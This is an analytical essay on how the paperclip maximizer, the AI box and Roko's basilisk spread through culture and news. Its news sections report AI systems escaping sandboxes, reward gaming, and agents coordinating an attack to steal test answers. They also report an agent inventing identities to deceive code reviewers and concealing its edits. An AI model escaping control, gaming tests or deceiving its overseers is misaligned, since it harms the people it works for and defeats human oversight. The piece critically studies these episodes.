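| Bostrom, 2003 | A mistake by programmers designing the goal system | A better design |
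| John and Mary | A user's careless request | A more precise request, or an AI that asks what the user meant |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | A process that leaves the AI with a goal nobody chose | A way to control or check which goals the process produces |

LessWrong has renamed its wiki entry "Squiggle Maximizer", after tiny molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. The new name makes the literal reading harder, because nobody would order molecular squiggles, though someone might conceivably order paperclips. The entry's account of the story's origin has also changed. An earlier copy, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), credits Bostrom with the first description, and the current text, last edited in April 2023, credits Yudkowsky. The rest of the entry does not yet fit the new title. It still gives the example of an AI whose goal is to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, and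 which reshapes every human face to produce them. That AI does exactly what its goal requires, so the fault lies with whoever chose the goal.

The popular reading has some basis in Bostrom's version, which does involve an assigned goal. He wrote that it would be up to the designers to specify a superintelligence's original motivations, and he recommended giving it an explicit top goal. Soon after describing the paperclip factories, he advised his readers to be "careful about what we wish for". Anyone who learned the story from him had good reason to read it as a warning about wishes. John's mistake still differs from that of Bostrom's programmers, who went wrong when building the machine, not when talking to it afterwards. Bostrom did not say what kind of mistake they had made, but it could have been a failure of training.

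A March 2003 mailing-list message by Yudkowsky, which LessWrong users have found, does not settle the matter either. In it he described hostile AIs as pure intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, and added that this seems stupid to us only because of our moral outlook. His point was that intelligence does not bring humane goals with it. He may well have meant what he says he meant, but in the quoted passage he does not explain where the paperclip goal would come from. The passage is therefore consistent with the correction he made nineteen years later, but does not confirm it.

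The choice of version matters because the story of John and Mary is much the easiest to answer. Rhizome's reviewer asked how likely it was that such a sophisticated AI would remain unable to interpret its creators' intentions. Against Mary this is a strong objection, since a superintelligence should be able to tell that John wanted a boxful. It has no force against the other two versions. Bostrom's machine could understand perfectly well what its programmers had wanted and go on making paperclips, because knowing what somebody wants is not the same as wanting it too. People who know only the popular version may therefore reject the argument for a reason that does not apply to it. (Whether today's language models have a single fixed goal of any kind is a separate question, on which many researchers have doubts.)

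### The AI box in a comic and a film

Randall Munroe's webcomic *xkcd* took up the AI box in a November 2014 strip called "AI-Box Experiment". One character explains that a box holds a superintelligent AI, which could persuade anyone to let it out. Another character opens the box. The AI, a small glowing ball, says that it liked the box and wants to go back in. When he refuses, it insists so alarmingly that he gives in.

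Munroe's strip keeps the premise that the AI gets what it wants by talking, but drops the premise that it wants to leave the box. The joke works because readers assume, as in the original story, that the AI wants to get out. Munroe also noticed a danger that Yudkowsky's rules left out. His keeper opens the box out of curiosity, before the AI has said anything.

In the strip's hover text, Munroe makes the "many gods" objection to Roko's basilisk. He claims to be working on an AI that will forever torment everyone who failed to make fun of the people who believe in the basilisk.

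Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, released in cinemas in January 2015, is a serious version of the AI-box thought experiment. Nathan, the head of a technology company, keeps a humanoid robot named Ava locked in his remote house and invites Caleb, a young employee, to judge whether she has a mind. Ava privately tells Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory when he builds the next model, and secretly changes the locks so she can escape. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether Ava could get Caleb to help her. She and another robot kill Nathan, and she leaves Caleb locked in the house.

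Nathan's test is close to the AI-box experiment, and the film keeps its main claim, that the weak point of a box is the person guarding it. The film also gives the AI a motive to escape, which the thought experiment lacks, because Ava's mind will be erased if she stays. But Ava is not obviously more intelligent than the two men, and she has advantages that Yudkowsky's rules exclude. Caleb can see her face, and Nathan chose him for the test and designed her to appeal to him. A viewer could conclude that the box would have been safe with a less lonely keeper or a robot without a face. However, three of Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers let him out after communicating with him only by text.

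### Rococo Basilisk and *Plaything*

Roko's basilisk entered pop music as a pun in the video for "Flesh Without Blood" (2015), a song by the Canadian musician Grimes. The video includes a character called Rococo Basilisk, dressed in the style of Marie Antoinette. Grimes said the character is "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence". Her description keeps the punishment but leaves out the reason for it, and viewers who did not already know the name would not have recognized the reference from the costume.

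In 2018, Musk thought of the same pun, found that Grimes had already made it, and wrote to her. She later said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. That May they appeared as a couple at the Met Gala, a fashion event in New York, and publications explaining how they met also had to explain the basilisk.

The Conversation described an AI rather different from Roko's. In its account, people who help to create the AI guarantee their own obsolescence, and the AI tortures those who "opposed or resisted its creation" to deter insurrection. A tyrant that punishes rebels is frightening, but it hardly preserves Roko's puzzle, which was that a benevolent AI might punish people who merely gave too little.

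Grimes came closer to the original later in 2018 with the song "We Appreciate Power". According to its press release, future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported their message and be "less likely to delete your offspring". Like Roko's argument, this is addressed directly to the audience. It also gives them a very easy way to satisfy the AI, as Roko did when he suggested a lottery ticket to his readers. Grimes was presumably joking, whereas Roko was apparently serious.

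"Plaything", a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, refers to the basilisk but tells a story much closer to the AI box. In the 1990s, a lonely games reviewer named Cameron takes home a game populated by small digital creatures. He comes to believe they are alive, learns to communicate with them, and spends decades building them better computers. In 2034 he gets himself arrested, asks the police for a pen and paper, and draws a code, which he holds up to the camera in the interview room. The code lets the creatures into the government's central computer. They send out a signal, and people everywhere collapse.

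The episode keeps two premises of the box argument, that confined software can escape by winning over one person and that a very narrow channel is enough. But Cameron never resists, so the audience does not see the AI persuade someone determined to refuse. He helps the creatures because he loves them, and they never make the basilisk's threat to punish those who failed to help.

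## How news reports use the thought experiments

Journalists who retell a thought experiment have to tell readers how seriously to take it. Some recent articles present Roko's basilisk as a frightening curiosity, while opinion writers use it to explain what people in the AI industry supposedly believe. In 2023, several outlets reported a thought experiment about a military drone as a real test. In 2026, AI systems did escape closed environments during testing, and reporters compared the escapes to fiction. The articles discussed here are selected examples, so they cannot show how common each use is.

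### The basilisk with a warning attached

*Roko's Basilisk* (Felton, 2025), published on the popular science website IFLScience, introduces readers to a "banned" thought experiment that they "might regret reading about". It places under the headline Roko's remark that anyone who still wants to know more after his warning deserves what they get. The article explains the prisoner's dilemma and timeless decision theory, and quotes Roko's sentence about donors who gave less than all their disposable income. It then calls the basilisk "a little silly to worry about in the literal sense", partly because the AI would have to use resources to punish people.

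The warning and the verdict contradict each other. If learning about the basilisk endangers people, Felton should not have published the article, which is the complaint Yudkowsky made against Roko. If it doesn't, readers have nothing to regret. The warning mainly attracts readers, like the title of Auerbach's 2014 article in *Slate*. It probably doesn't harm most of them, although the 2016 survey suggests that people with anxiety disorders may be an exception.

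Felton quotes the 2010 exchange at length but wrongly attributes to Yudkowsky a sentence from Roko's post about a person at the institute who had terrible nightmares. As a result, Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, seems to be vouching for the harm himself. Felton's quotation from Yudkowsky's reply stops at the words in capital letters and leaves out his advice to ignore such threats. The article says that LessWrong banned the subject "briefly" but later says that the ban lasted several years.

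The Croatian newspaper 24sata went further in a July 2026 photo story labelled as made with the help of AI. One of the first captions tells readers that they have become targets by reading it. Later captions describe eternal torture in a simulation and call the threat real because it is logically inevitable. But about two-thirds of the way through, the story reports that most experts view the idea with contempt and that most AI researchers find it logically fragile. It ends by telling readers that they can never unlearn what they now know.

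24sata also calls the basilisk an information hazard of the worst kind. The term strictly means a risk of harm from spreading true information, so it would not cover an argument that most experts reject, though such an argument could still upset someone.

Both articles present the threat and then try to reassure readers, but the reassurance is fairly weak. They argue that punishment would waste resources, an objection Roko's decision theory was meant to get around. 24sata adds the better point that a rival AI might punish people for helping the first one. Neither article mentions what is probably the strongest reason not to worry, which is that nobody can check whether a machine that does not exist would carry out its threat.

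### The basilisk as a key to the AI industry

Opinion writers use the basilisk differently. Albert Burneko's September 2026 column for Defector, *What If We Could Have A Future?*, starts from two Twitter posts by engineers at the AI company Anthropic. One wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The other put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Burneko observes that nearly everyone in the industry who says such things keeps building AI, though one of these two engineers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned.

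Burneko concludes that the alarmed insiders want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people argue about how to build it instead of whether to. In his view, they do not want anyone to stop or slow it. He suggests that they may do this for marketing reasons, or because they enjoy believing that humanity's fate depends on their work. He also allows that some of them may sincerely expect a catastrophe. But he says they do not believe in a future in which people decide together not to permit such a technology. He sees "the basic trick of Roko's Basilisk" in this, because the story presents an imagined future as fixed, one that people must adapt to before it arrives.

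Part of this argument is strong. An engineer who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction can justify staying in the job if someone less careful would otherwise build the same thing, but this assumes that people cannot agree to stop. Burneko is right to demand an argument for that assumption, because a widespread belief that nobody can stop a technology makes it harder to stop.

The basilisk adds little to this. Burneko describes it as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists", but names nobody in the industry who accepts it, and neither of the posts he quotes mentions it. Even in the community where the basilisk began, most people who answered the 2016 survey's question about Roko's argument rejected it. The basilisk's best-known connection to a technology executive is the pun that brought Musk and Grimes together.

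The basilisk is also not a premise of the main arguments about AI risk, which are that an AI could acquire goals nobody intended, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to resist control. In NPR's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026), for example, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues from the behaviour of AI models in a test and doesn't mention future punishment. Soares also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose warning against building superintelligence shows that a person can predict doom without treating AI as inevitable. He is not a counterexample to Burneko's claim about insiders, however, because he doesn't work for an AI company.

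Even if Burneko offers the basilisk as a parallel and not as a premise, the parallel fits only some versions of the story. Roko wanted the AI's designers to choose a different goal for it, so human decisions matter a great deal in his version. Burneko repeats the version in which people had "better help", which comes from later retellings such as *Business Insider*'s in 2014.

Burneko's Defector column also dismisses the engineers' claims as laughable when applied to today's AI, which it likens to autocorrect. But the engineers were talking about the coming decade, and today's AI can already do things autocorrect cannot. Two months before the column appeared, AI agents had broken into a company's servers without a person directing them, though this is a very long way from human extinction.

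HeadTopics' *Basilisco de Roku*, a Spanish-language article on an aggregator site, uses the story similarly but with less argument. Its headline calls the basilisk the vision that unites the leaders of AI, but the text describes those leaders as divided among accelerationists (who want to develop the technology as fast as possible), catastrophists (who fear extinction), transhumanists and several other groups. It quotes none of them on the basilisk. Both articles use the basilisk mainly as a label for people the writer finds strange, and a reader could conclude that the case for worrying about AI depends on the thought experiment.

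### A drone that killed its operator only in a story

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference in London. The Royal Aeronautical Society's long report, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, summarized his talk near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films.

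According to the summary, "one simulated test" involved a drone with orders to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike, but the drone earned points by destroying sites. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

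The story is a compact illustration of instrumental convergence. It also shows that patching a bad goal with a penalty can block one way of getting around the operator and leave others open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 sites worth 10 points each and that the operator forbids half of the strikes. An obedient drone scores 100, and a drone that kills the operator first scores 200. A penalty of 150 for killing the operator reduces that 200 to 50, which is less than the obedient drone scores, but a drone that destroys the tower instead still scores 200.

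Nobody had run the test. On 2 June, after the story had spread widely, the Society added a notice to its report. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military (quoted in Full Fact, *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told reporters the same day that the service had conducted no such simulations.

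Hamilton said that he misspoke, but the Air Force's explanation was slightly different. According to Navy Times (2023), Stefanek said that Hamilton's comments had probably been "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". Hamilton's explanation fits the Society's quotations from him better, because "We were training it in simulation" and "We trained the system" are hard to read as descriptions of a hypothetical case in any context.

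Journalists who repeated the story had some excuse, since they had a named officer, a respectable society and a detailed quotation. The story also appeared within days of an open letter in which technology executives and engineers warned that AI could wipe out humanity. PC Gamer presented the simulation as real and said it made a "Skynet-style" end of the world seem more plausible. But Full Fact cites a BBC report that several experts in defence and AI were "very sceptical" of the first accounts.

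The corrections varied in quality. Willison (2023), who had quoted the passage on his blog on 1 June, added a note inside the quotation, so readers of the passage would see it. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* acknowledged that the site had picked up the story, and it printed the original wording beside the retraction. The aviation site Aviacionline added "let's hope" to its report that it was all a misunderstanding.

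The most confusing report is The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”*. The military news site asked the Air Force for details but published before it got an answer. It later added a new headline and several updates but kept the original text, which still discusses "the extremely worrying test". The site had raised good questions in that text, such as why the programmers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks altogether. These questions were reasons to doubt that the test had happened, but the site treated them as details missing from its account of a real test.

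The War Zone questioned whether Air Force headquarters would know about an obscure test at one base. Full Fact said it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run. It also could not find out where the thought experiment had come from. It concluded that no evidence remained for the story after the original source backtracked.

Hamilton defended his example by saying that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He was partly right, because anyone can see that the scoring rules reward an attack on the operator. But a drone would discover this only if it could aim at the operator and its training linked the operator's death to a higher score. Only a test could show whether a particular system would discover it, so it mattered a great deal whether the test had taken place.

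### The escape that somebody asked for

Three years later, AI companies reported real escapes. In April 2026, Anthropic published several hundred pages about Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a general reader's guide to these documents, describes how an Anthropic researcher was eating a sandwich in a park when he got an email from an instance of the model that was not supposed to have internet access.

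During a test, a simulated user instructed an early version of Mythos to try to escape its sandbox. The model found a way through the software, reached the internet and emailed the researcher. It also described its method on several obscure but public websites, which Anthropic called "an unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

The model was following an instruction when it escaped, so the escape shows that it could get out of that sandbox, but not that it would have tried to without being told. The posting was risky and nobody had requested it, which makes it better evidence that the model might act against its developers' wishes. A news report that leaves out the instruction makes the escape look more alarming than the posting.

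Several reports left it out. *Yapay zeka kaçtı*, from the Turkish daily Sözcü, said in its headline that the AI had escaped and declared its freedom by email. In this version, the engineer thinks the model is safe in its "digital cell" until he reads a short message saying it has got out. The report adds that Mythos escaped through a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* lists that flaw as a separate discovery and does not connect it with the escape.

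More sober publications made the same omission. *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026), a July report by the news agency AFP, covers the episode in one sentence, which says that Mythos emailed Anthropic's Sam Bowman to say it was surfing the internet despite its isolation. The next sentence quotes Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, who says that people do not know how to prevent this completely. His remark is still true of an escape that somebody requested, but a reader would think that the model had decided to leave by itself.

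Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) studied Anthropic's documents closely and wrote *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* for policymakers. They present the escape as an example of "reckless, deceptive, and unauthorized actions in pursuit of user-assigned objectives", but do not say that escaping was the assigned objective. They also mention the public posting, which fits their description much better, and report Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

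### The break-in at Hugging Face

Then in July, AI models escaped without anyone asking them to. On the 16th, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work toward a goal by itself.) The company did not know whose agent it was, and according to NPR it had gone to the police because it believed human hackers were using AI. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had broken in during a test.

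The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* explains the test clearly. OpenAI gave its latest models a standard set of hacking problems, called ExploitGym, to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. It suspended the restrictions that make its public models refuse such work, and put the models in a sandbox with no internet access, apart from an internal service that supplied the software they needed. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions to the test problems.

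Hindustan Times' *The machine that picked its own lock* cites a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed source said that OpenAI had deliberately left one of the models without some of the usual corrective training. If that is true, the test is weaker evidence about the models that the public uses.

Most reports of the break-in, even very short ones, kept the main facts about the test. Toohey (2026), in *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out*, explains in one sentence that OpenAI "switches off its models' safety brakes and dares them to break into things". International Business Times' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue, Broke Out of Testing Sandbox*, despite its more dramatic headline, says that OpenAI had disabled the safety filters on purpose. Briefly News' *OpenAI Agent 'Breaks Out of Sandbox' and Launches Cyber Attack* is an exception. It says that the agent acted without human instruction,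 but not that OpenAI had set it hacking problems or removed its safeguards.

The early reports agreed that the models had broken in to steal the answers, much like students cheating in an exam. In August, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organization that tests advanced AI models, published findings that complicated this account. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra. She too had assumed that the agents were after the answer keys, but she learned that they had already worked out a general method for extracting the answer to any ExploitGym task.

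The scale also surprised Cotra. Reports in July mentioned two or three models, but many copies of a model can run at once. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. The comparison to a single clever student looking for an answer sheet left out this cooperation, which Cotra found one of the most worrying features of the incident.

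### How well the AI box fits

Journalists seldom compared the break-in to the AI-box story, which also involves a machine finding its way out of a closed environment. Two news searches for the AI-box experiment returned twenty results, none of which named it in the headline or opening paragraphs. The Economist wrote that the break-in sounded like "something out of a sci-fi film". Online commenters quoted by Briefly News joked that the AI had become self-aware and cheated on an exam, or asked it to delete everyone's loans.

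The comparison would have needed some care, because the AI in Yudkowsky's story gets out by persuading its gatekeeper, while the AI systems in 2026 got out through faulty software or faulty arrangements.

| Case | Whether anyone asked the AI to get out | How it reached the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| The AI-box story | No | It persuades its gatekeeper |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Yes, a simulated user did | It found a way through the software |
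| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | No | They found an unknown flaw in a software service |
| Anthropic's models, disclosed in July 2026 | No | The testers had left internet access open by mistake |

The last case hardly counts as an escape. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test gave them live access to the internet. One stole credentials, another uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded, and an older model kept attacking after it began to suspect that its target was real. Critics of the AI-box games had objected that the gatekeeper knows that nothing real is at stake. These models had been told the same thing, so only the older model's conduct is good evidence of what an AI would do to a target it thought might be real.

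*Побег из песочницы* (2026), an analysis in Троицкий вариант — Наука, a Russian newspaper run by scientists and science journalists, criticizes the press for combining the OpenAI and Anthropic cases into a single story about neural networks escaping. It also stresses that people had removed the safeguards in OpenAI's test as a condition of the experiment. The criticism is justified because the two cases call for different remedies. A company can avoid repeating Anthropic's mistake by checking its settings, but it cannot check for a previously unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's test.

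These events weaken the proposal Yudkowsky was arguing against, that builders can keep an AI sealed off until they are sure it is safe. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* argues more generally that a software sandbox has flaws of its own, and that a model better than people at finding flaws may find them first. The events do not show whether Yudkowsky was right about persuasion, because an AI that can escape through a software flaw does not need to persuade anyone. Gang Wang, a computer scientist quoted by AFP, suggested cutting the internet connection entirely, which would bring the sandbox closer to the sealed box in the thought experiment, where the gatekeeper is the remaining weakness.

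The motive in the Hugging Face case is closer to the paperclip story. OpenAI said its models went to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal. Ladish told AFP that they seemed to have escaped before they had any plan for using the internet. He considered this almost predictable because freedom helps a system pursue its goals, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence. However, OpenAI had asked these models to attack software and had removed their usual reluctance to do so. They may simply have attacked whatever software they could reach, and that explanation fits Ladish's observation about as well.

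The closest real case to the AI box got much less attention. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent under test had tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used software project. Human reviewers must approve changes to the project, so they act as gatekeepers. According to the institute's report, which Moody quotes, the agent researched these people, invented several identities and used them to win a reviewer's approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged real people to persuade them to run its code, behaviour the institute had never seen before.

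The incident still only partly resembles Yudkowsky's experiment. The agent already had internet access, so it was not arguing for its release, and it relied on false identities. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers knew that the other party wanted to get out, and they had resolved to refuse, whereas the reviewers had no such warning. The incident shows that an AI agent may try to manipulate the people who guard a system, but it doesn't show how often a guard who expects this would give in.

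### The argument over "rogue"

When NPR asked Soares whether humans were still in charge, he said yes, but perhaps not for long. He said nobody had told OpenAI's models to cheat, and that they "didn't care" about what their makers wanted. He expects "a bad ending" if companies race to make AI smarter before they know how to make it care. He also saw some good in the episode, because researchers who learn how models come to ignore instructions have a better chance of correcting them.

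NPR's article compares the test to a closed-book exam and does not mention that OpenAI had suspended the models' restrictions. The suspension matters for Soares's argument because if a company deliberately makes a model less inclined to refuse harmful requests, the model's apparent indifference is partly the company's doing. Soares could answer that OpenAI had relaxed the rules about hacking inside the test but had never permitted the models to leave it. That seems fair, but it depends on whether the models could tell the difference. Ladish told AFP that the models understood OpenAI did not want them to break out and did it anyway. If he is right, they resemble Bostrom's paperclip machine in that their behavior did not come from a misunderstanding.

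Moody, writing for the technology site Techdirt, objects to the language in much of the coverage, calling "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. The word suggests a servant that turned against its master, which draws attention to the machine's character and away from the people who removed the safeguards and built the sandbox. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge focuses on those people. She says in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI models escape Sandbox, hack Hugging Face during security test* that the incident suggests OpenAI's sandbox was not secure enough, though the article itself says the models "went rogue".

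Moody himself found it difficult to avoid human terms. He describes agents that pressed one another to sacrifice their own tasks for the good of the group, and admits that it is hard to see what other words would work. He objects to such terms without denying the danger, and quotes Cotra's judgement that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Soares's argument can also be stated in terms of behaviour, without the word "rogue": the models left the sandbox without being told to, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent this.

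News reports have used the word "rogue" for both a thought experiment and a real break-in. Navy Times called the 2023 story about a hypothetical drone a "killer-drone-gone-rogue episode", and three years later International Business Times used "rogue" for OpenAI's agents, which had broken into a company. The choice of words matters most to readers who see only the headline.

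## Why some thought experiments spread more than others

By the end of 2018, the paperclip maximizer had become a game with more than a million players, and Roko's basilisk had appeared in magazines, a song and celebrity gossip. The AI box inspired a comic strip and resembles the plot of a successful film, but journalists seldom mentioned it even in 2026, when AI systems were getting out of closed environments. Other ideas from the same writers hardly spread beyond the circles where they began. Psychologists who study rumours and urban legends have proposed several reasons why some stories spread, which may also apply to these thought experiments.

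### What the counts show

No count seems to cover all three stories in the same way over the same period, so nobody can rank them confidently. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Know Your Meme, which shows how often visitors have opened each entry.

| Story | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Roko's basilisk | Views of Know Your Meme's entry by November 2025 | 38,284 |
| Roko's basilisk | Views of the video for Grimes's "We Appreciate Power" in its first two days, November 2018 | More than 400,000 |
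| Paperclip maximizer | Views of Know Your Meme's entry by February 2026 | 56,249 |
| Paperclip maximizer | Players of *Universal Paperclips* by April 2018 | About 1.2 million |
| AI box | None comparable | |

The count for *Paperclip Maximizer* is almost 50% higher than the one for the basilisk, but it was recorded three months later, and the two entries may not have been online for the same length of time. Visitors to a meme site are also not typical of the public. The larger figures are even harder to interpret, because many people watched the video just to hear the song or played the game just for fun.

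Attention to the thought experiments came in bursts, which often had little to do with the arguments. Know Your Meme added its entry on Roko's basilisk two days after Grimes released her video. In September 2025, people noticed that an executive working on Meta's AI glasses was called Rocco Basilico, and one joke about his name got more than 10,000 likes in a day. Know Your Meme's guide to the joke, *Why Are People Freaking Out About 'Rocco Basilico'* (2025), drew 11,692 views, nearly a third as many as the main entry had collected in seven years. The paperclip maximizer had its own burst in October 2017, when Lantz released his game. Players started a wiki about the game within two days, and *Wired* and *The Verge* used it to write about the dangers of AI.

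Two ideas from the same circles seem to have spread less without such help. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens an astronomical harm to get something small. There are no comparable counts for these ideas, but neither seems to have inspired a well-known song or game, and both terms are used mainly by philosophers and on forums like LessWrong.

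More people may know the idea of the treacherous turn than know the term. Anyone who saw *Ex Machina* has watched something very like it, because Ava is friendly to Caleb until she no longer needs him. A count of searches for the term would leave out viewers who know the idea only from the film.

### Emotion and simple plots

One explanation is that people pass on stories that stir strong emotions. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) tested this on urban legends in *Emotional Selection in Memes*. They chose disgust because people's desire to spread it is less obvious than their desire to spread fear, for example, which is a common draw in books and films.

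In their first study, 63 Duke University students read stories from a pool of 112 legends, most of them chosen for being disgusting. The students rated how each story made them feel, whether it seemed plausible, how well it worked as a story, and whether they would pass it on. With the other ratings held constant, they were more willing to pass on the more disgusting stories (a regression coefficient of 0.27). Interest (0.49) and plausibility (0.34) were stronger predictors. Practical information and moral lessons made no clear difference, and students were less willing to pass on stories with rich plots (−0.24).

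Disgusting legends might differ from others in some way the ratings had missed, so the researchers rewrote 12 legends in three versions each. In one legend, a man buys a soft drink with a dead rat in it and either smells something wrong and drinks nothing, drinks the liquid, or swallows bits of the rat as well. Each of 42 students read all 12 legends at a single level of disgust, and those who read the most disgusting versions were the most willing to pass them on. The mild and middle versions did not differ significantly. In a third study, legends with more disgusting elements appeared on more websites. This is useful evidence because the first two studies only asked students what they would do.

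None of the thought experiments is disgusting, so these results help explain their spread only if other emotions work in the same way. Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, found some evidence that they do. They studied which of nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles made the newspaper's list of most emailed articles, controlling for where and how long each appeared on the website. According to the abstract, awe, anger and anxiety all made articles more likely to spread. But readers also shared positive articles more than negative ones, and that finding doesn't explain why a story about torture would spread.

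Fear alone does not seem to make a thought experiment well known. The basilisk has made some people anxious, including about a fifth of those who answered the question in the 2016 survey. But the treacherous turn is also frightening, arguably more so than a machine that makes paperclips, and it has not become as well known.

The result about plots may better explain why some thought experiments spread more than others. Bostrom described the paperclip machine in only two sentences. Roko's post included decision theory and a quantum lottery ticket, but people who retold it left out the lottery ticket and usually most of the theory. Pascal's mugging also has a short plot, but listeners have to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm to see why it is a puzzle.

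Heath and colleagues also expected people retelling stories to change them in ways that strengthen the emotion. They cite a rumour from the Detroit race riots of 1943 about an attack on a white woman. In later versions the attacker had killed her, and then thrown her baby into the river. Reports of the harm done by Roko's post grew similarly, from one person's nightmares to several users' breakdowns. But some retellings, such as the press release for Grimes's song, made the basilisk milder.

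Plausibility is hard to compare between urban legends and thought experiments, because people tell urban legends as true but usually present thought experiments as imaginary. The story of the drone that killed its operator is an exception, since it spread widely as a report of a real test. It might have attracted much less attention if Hamilton had introduced it as hypothetical.

### Threats, even unlikely ones

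Some psychologists think that people have a special interest in threats, separate from their interest in emotional or negative material. Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer tested this in four studies (abstract reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, 2017). Participants preferred information about threats both when they passed information along a chain, in three of the studies, and when they chose which information to receive, in the fourth. A general preference for negative or emotional material did not explain this result, which held when the researchers presented the threat as very unlikely.

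That last result seems to fit the basilisk, which most people retell without thinking it at all likely. Blaine and Boyer suggest that the preference comes from evolved ways of detecting threats and managing errors. In their account, ignoring a real danger can do far more harm than heeding a false alarm, so it can make sense to pay attention to improbable warnings.

People who share these thought experiments may also benefit. In five studies reported in *Threat-related information suggests competence*, Boyer and Parren asked participants which of two sources knew more, when only one had mentioned a danger. The results suggest that mentioning a danger makes a source seem more competent. Someone who warns friends about a future AI might therefore gain a little standing, whether or not the warning is useful.

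These effects are small and may not apply to a story as different as the basilisk. According to the American Council on Science and Health, Blaine and Boyer used a small number of paid online volunteers and short descriptions of products such as hair dye, running shoes and acne medication. A warning about hair dye is useful because people can stop using it, whereas most people who hear about the basilisk can only worry about it or laugh.

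Boyer and Parren also worked on a later study, *Individual Choose-to-Transmit Decisions Reveal Little Preference for Transmitting Negative or High-Arousal Content* (Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues, 2018), in which Americans said which stories they would pass on. Participants were more willing to tell emotional stories to friends than to strangers or people they disliked, but their overall preference for negative or exciting stories was weak. The researchers concluded that none of the major theories easily explained these results. Because researchers from the same group have reported such different findings, it would be rash to explain the basilisk's fame by a general appetite for threats.

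The same project did find that participants preferred to pass on stories they had modified themselves, so a story that is easy to adapt gives people a reason to retell it. This fits the thought experiments fairly well, since many people who retold them also changed them. Chiang and Stross replaced the AI with companies, and Munroe's boxed AI wanted to stay in its box.

### What people remember

People can only retell what they remember. One theory is that they best remember concepts that break one or two ordinary expectations but otherwise make sense. Teaching slides from the Cultural Evolution Society contrast an invisible ladder with one that is also weightless, talks, reads minds and is in two places at once. By this theory, the first ladder is easier to remember because it is odd enough to notice but still simple.

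Norenzayan and colleagues tested the theory in 2006 by asking people to recall lists with different proportions of ordinary and strange concepts. A week later, people remembered the lists with a few strange concepts best. The slides also report that researchers disagree about the best number of strange elements in a story. One estimate is one or two, and another is two or three. *Counterintuitiveness in Folktales* says that the earliest experiments found the predicted advantage but more recent ones gave mixed results. The advantage may depend on placing a strange concept inside a story.

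The paperclip maximizer fits the theory because it adds one absurd goal to an otherwise ordinary factory. The original basilisk does not fit, because a reader has to accept an AI that punishes people for past behavior, a threat from someone who cannot contact them, and the idea that a simulation of them is them. The popular version keeps little more than the AI and the punishment, roughly as the theory predicts.

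The theory can give almost any answer, depending on how one counts the strange elements. An AI that talks might have counted as strange in 2002, when Yudkowsky described the AI-box experiment, but it would hardly count now that people talk to AI systems every day. The treacherous turn also has only one strange element, a machine that hides its intentions, so the theory does not explain why the term is so little known.

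People also seem to remember relationships especially well. Live Science's *Why Some Urban Legends Go Viral* reports that stories with social information stay in memory longer than stories about survival. The basilisk story has plenty of social information, including blackmail, a founder shouting at a user, and a couple who met through a pun. The AI box is a contest of wills between a prisoner and a guard. But the paperclip story became popular even though it has no relationships in it.

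### The chain-letter comparison

Heath and colleagues mention the biologist Richard Dawkins's example of an idea that can spread without being true, a chain letter that threatens doom if the recipient does not copy it. The basilisk looks similar because people become targets by hearing about it. The other two stories lack this feature, since a paperclip maximizer would kill people who had never heard of it, and an escaped AI's actions would not depend on who had read about the box.

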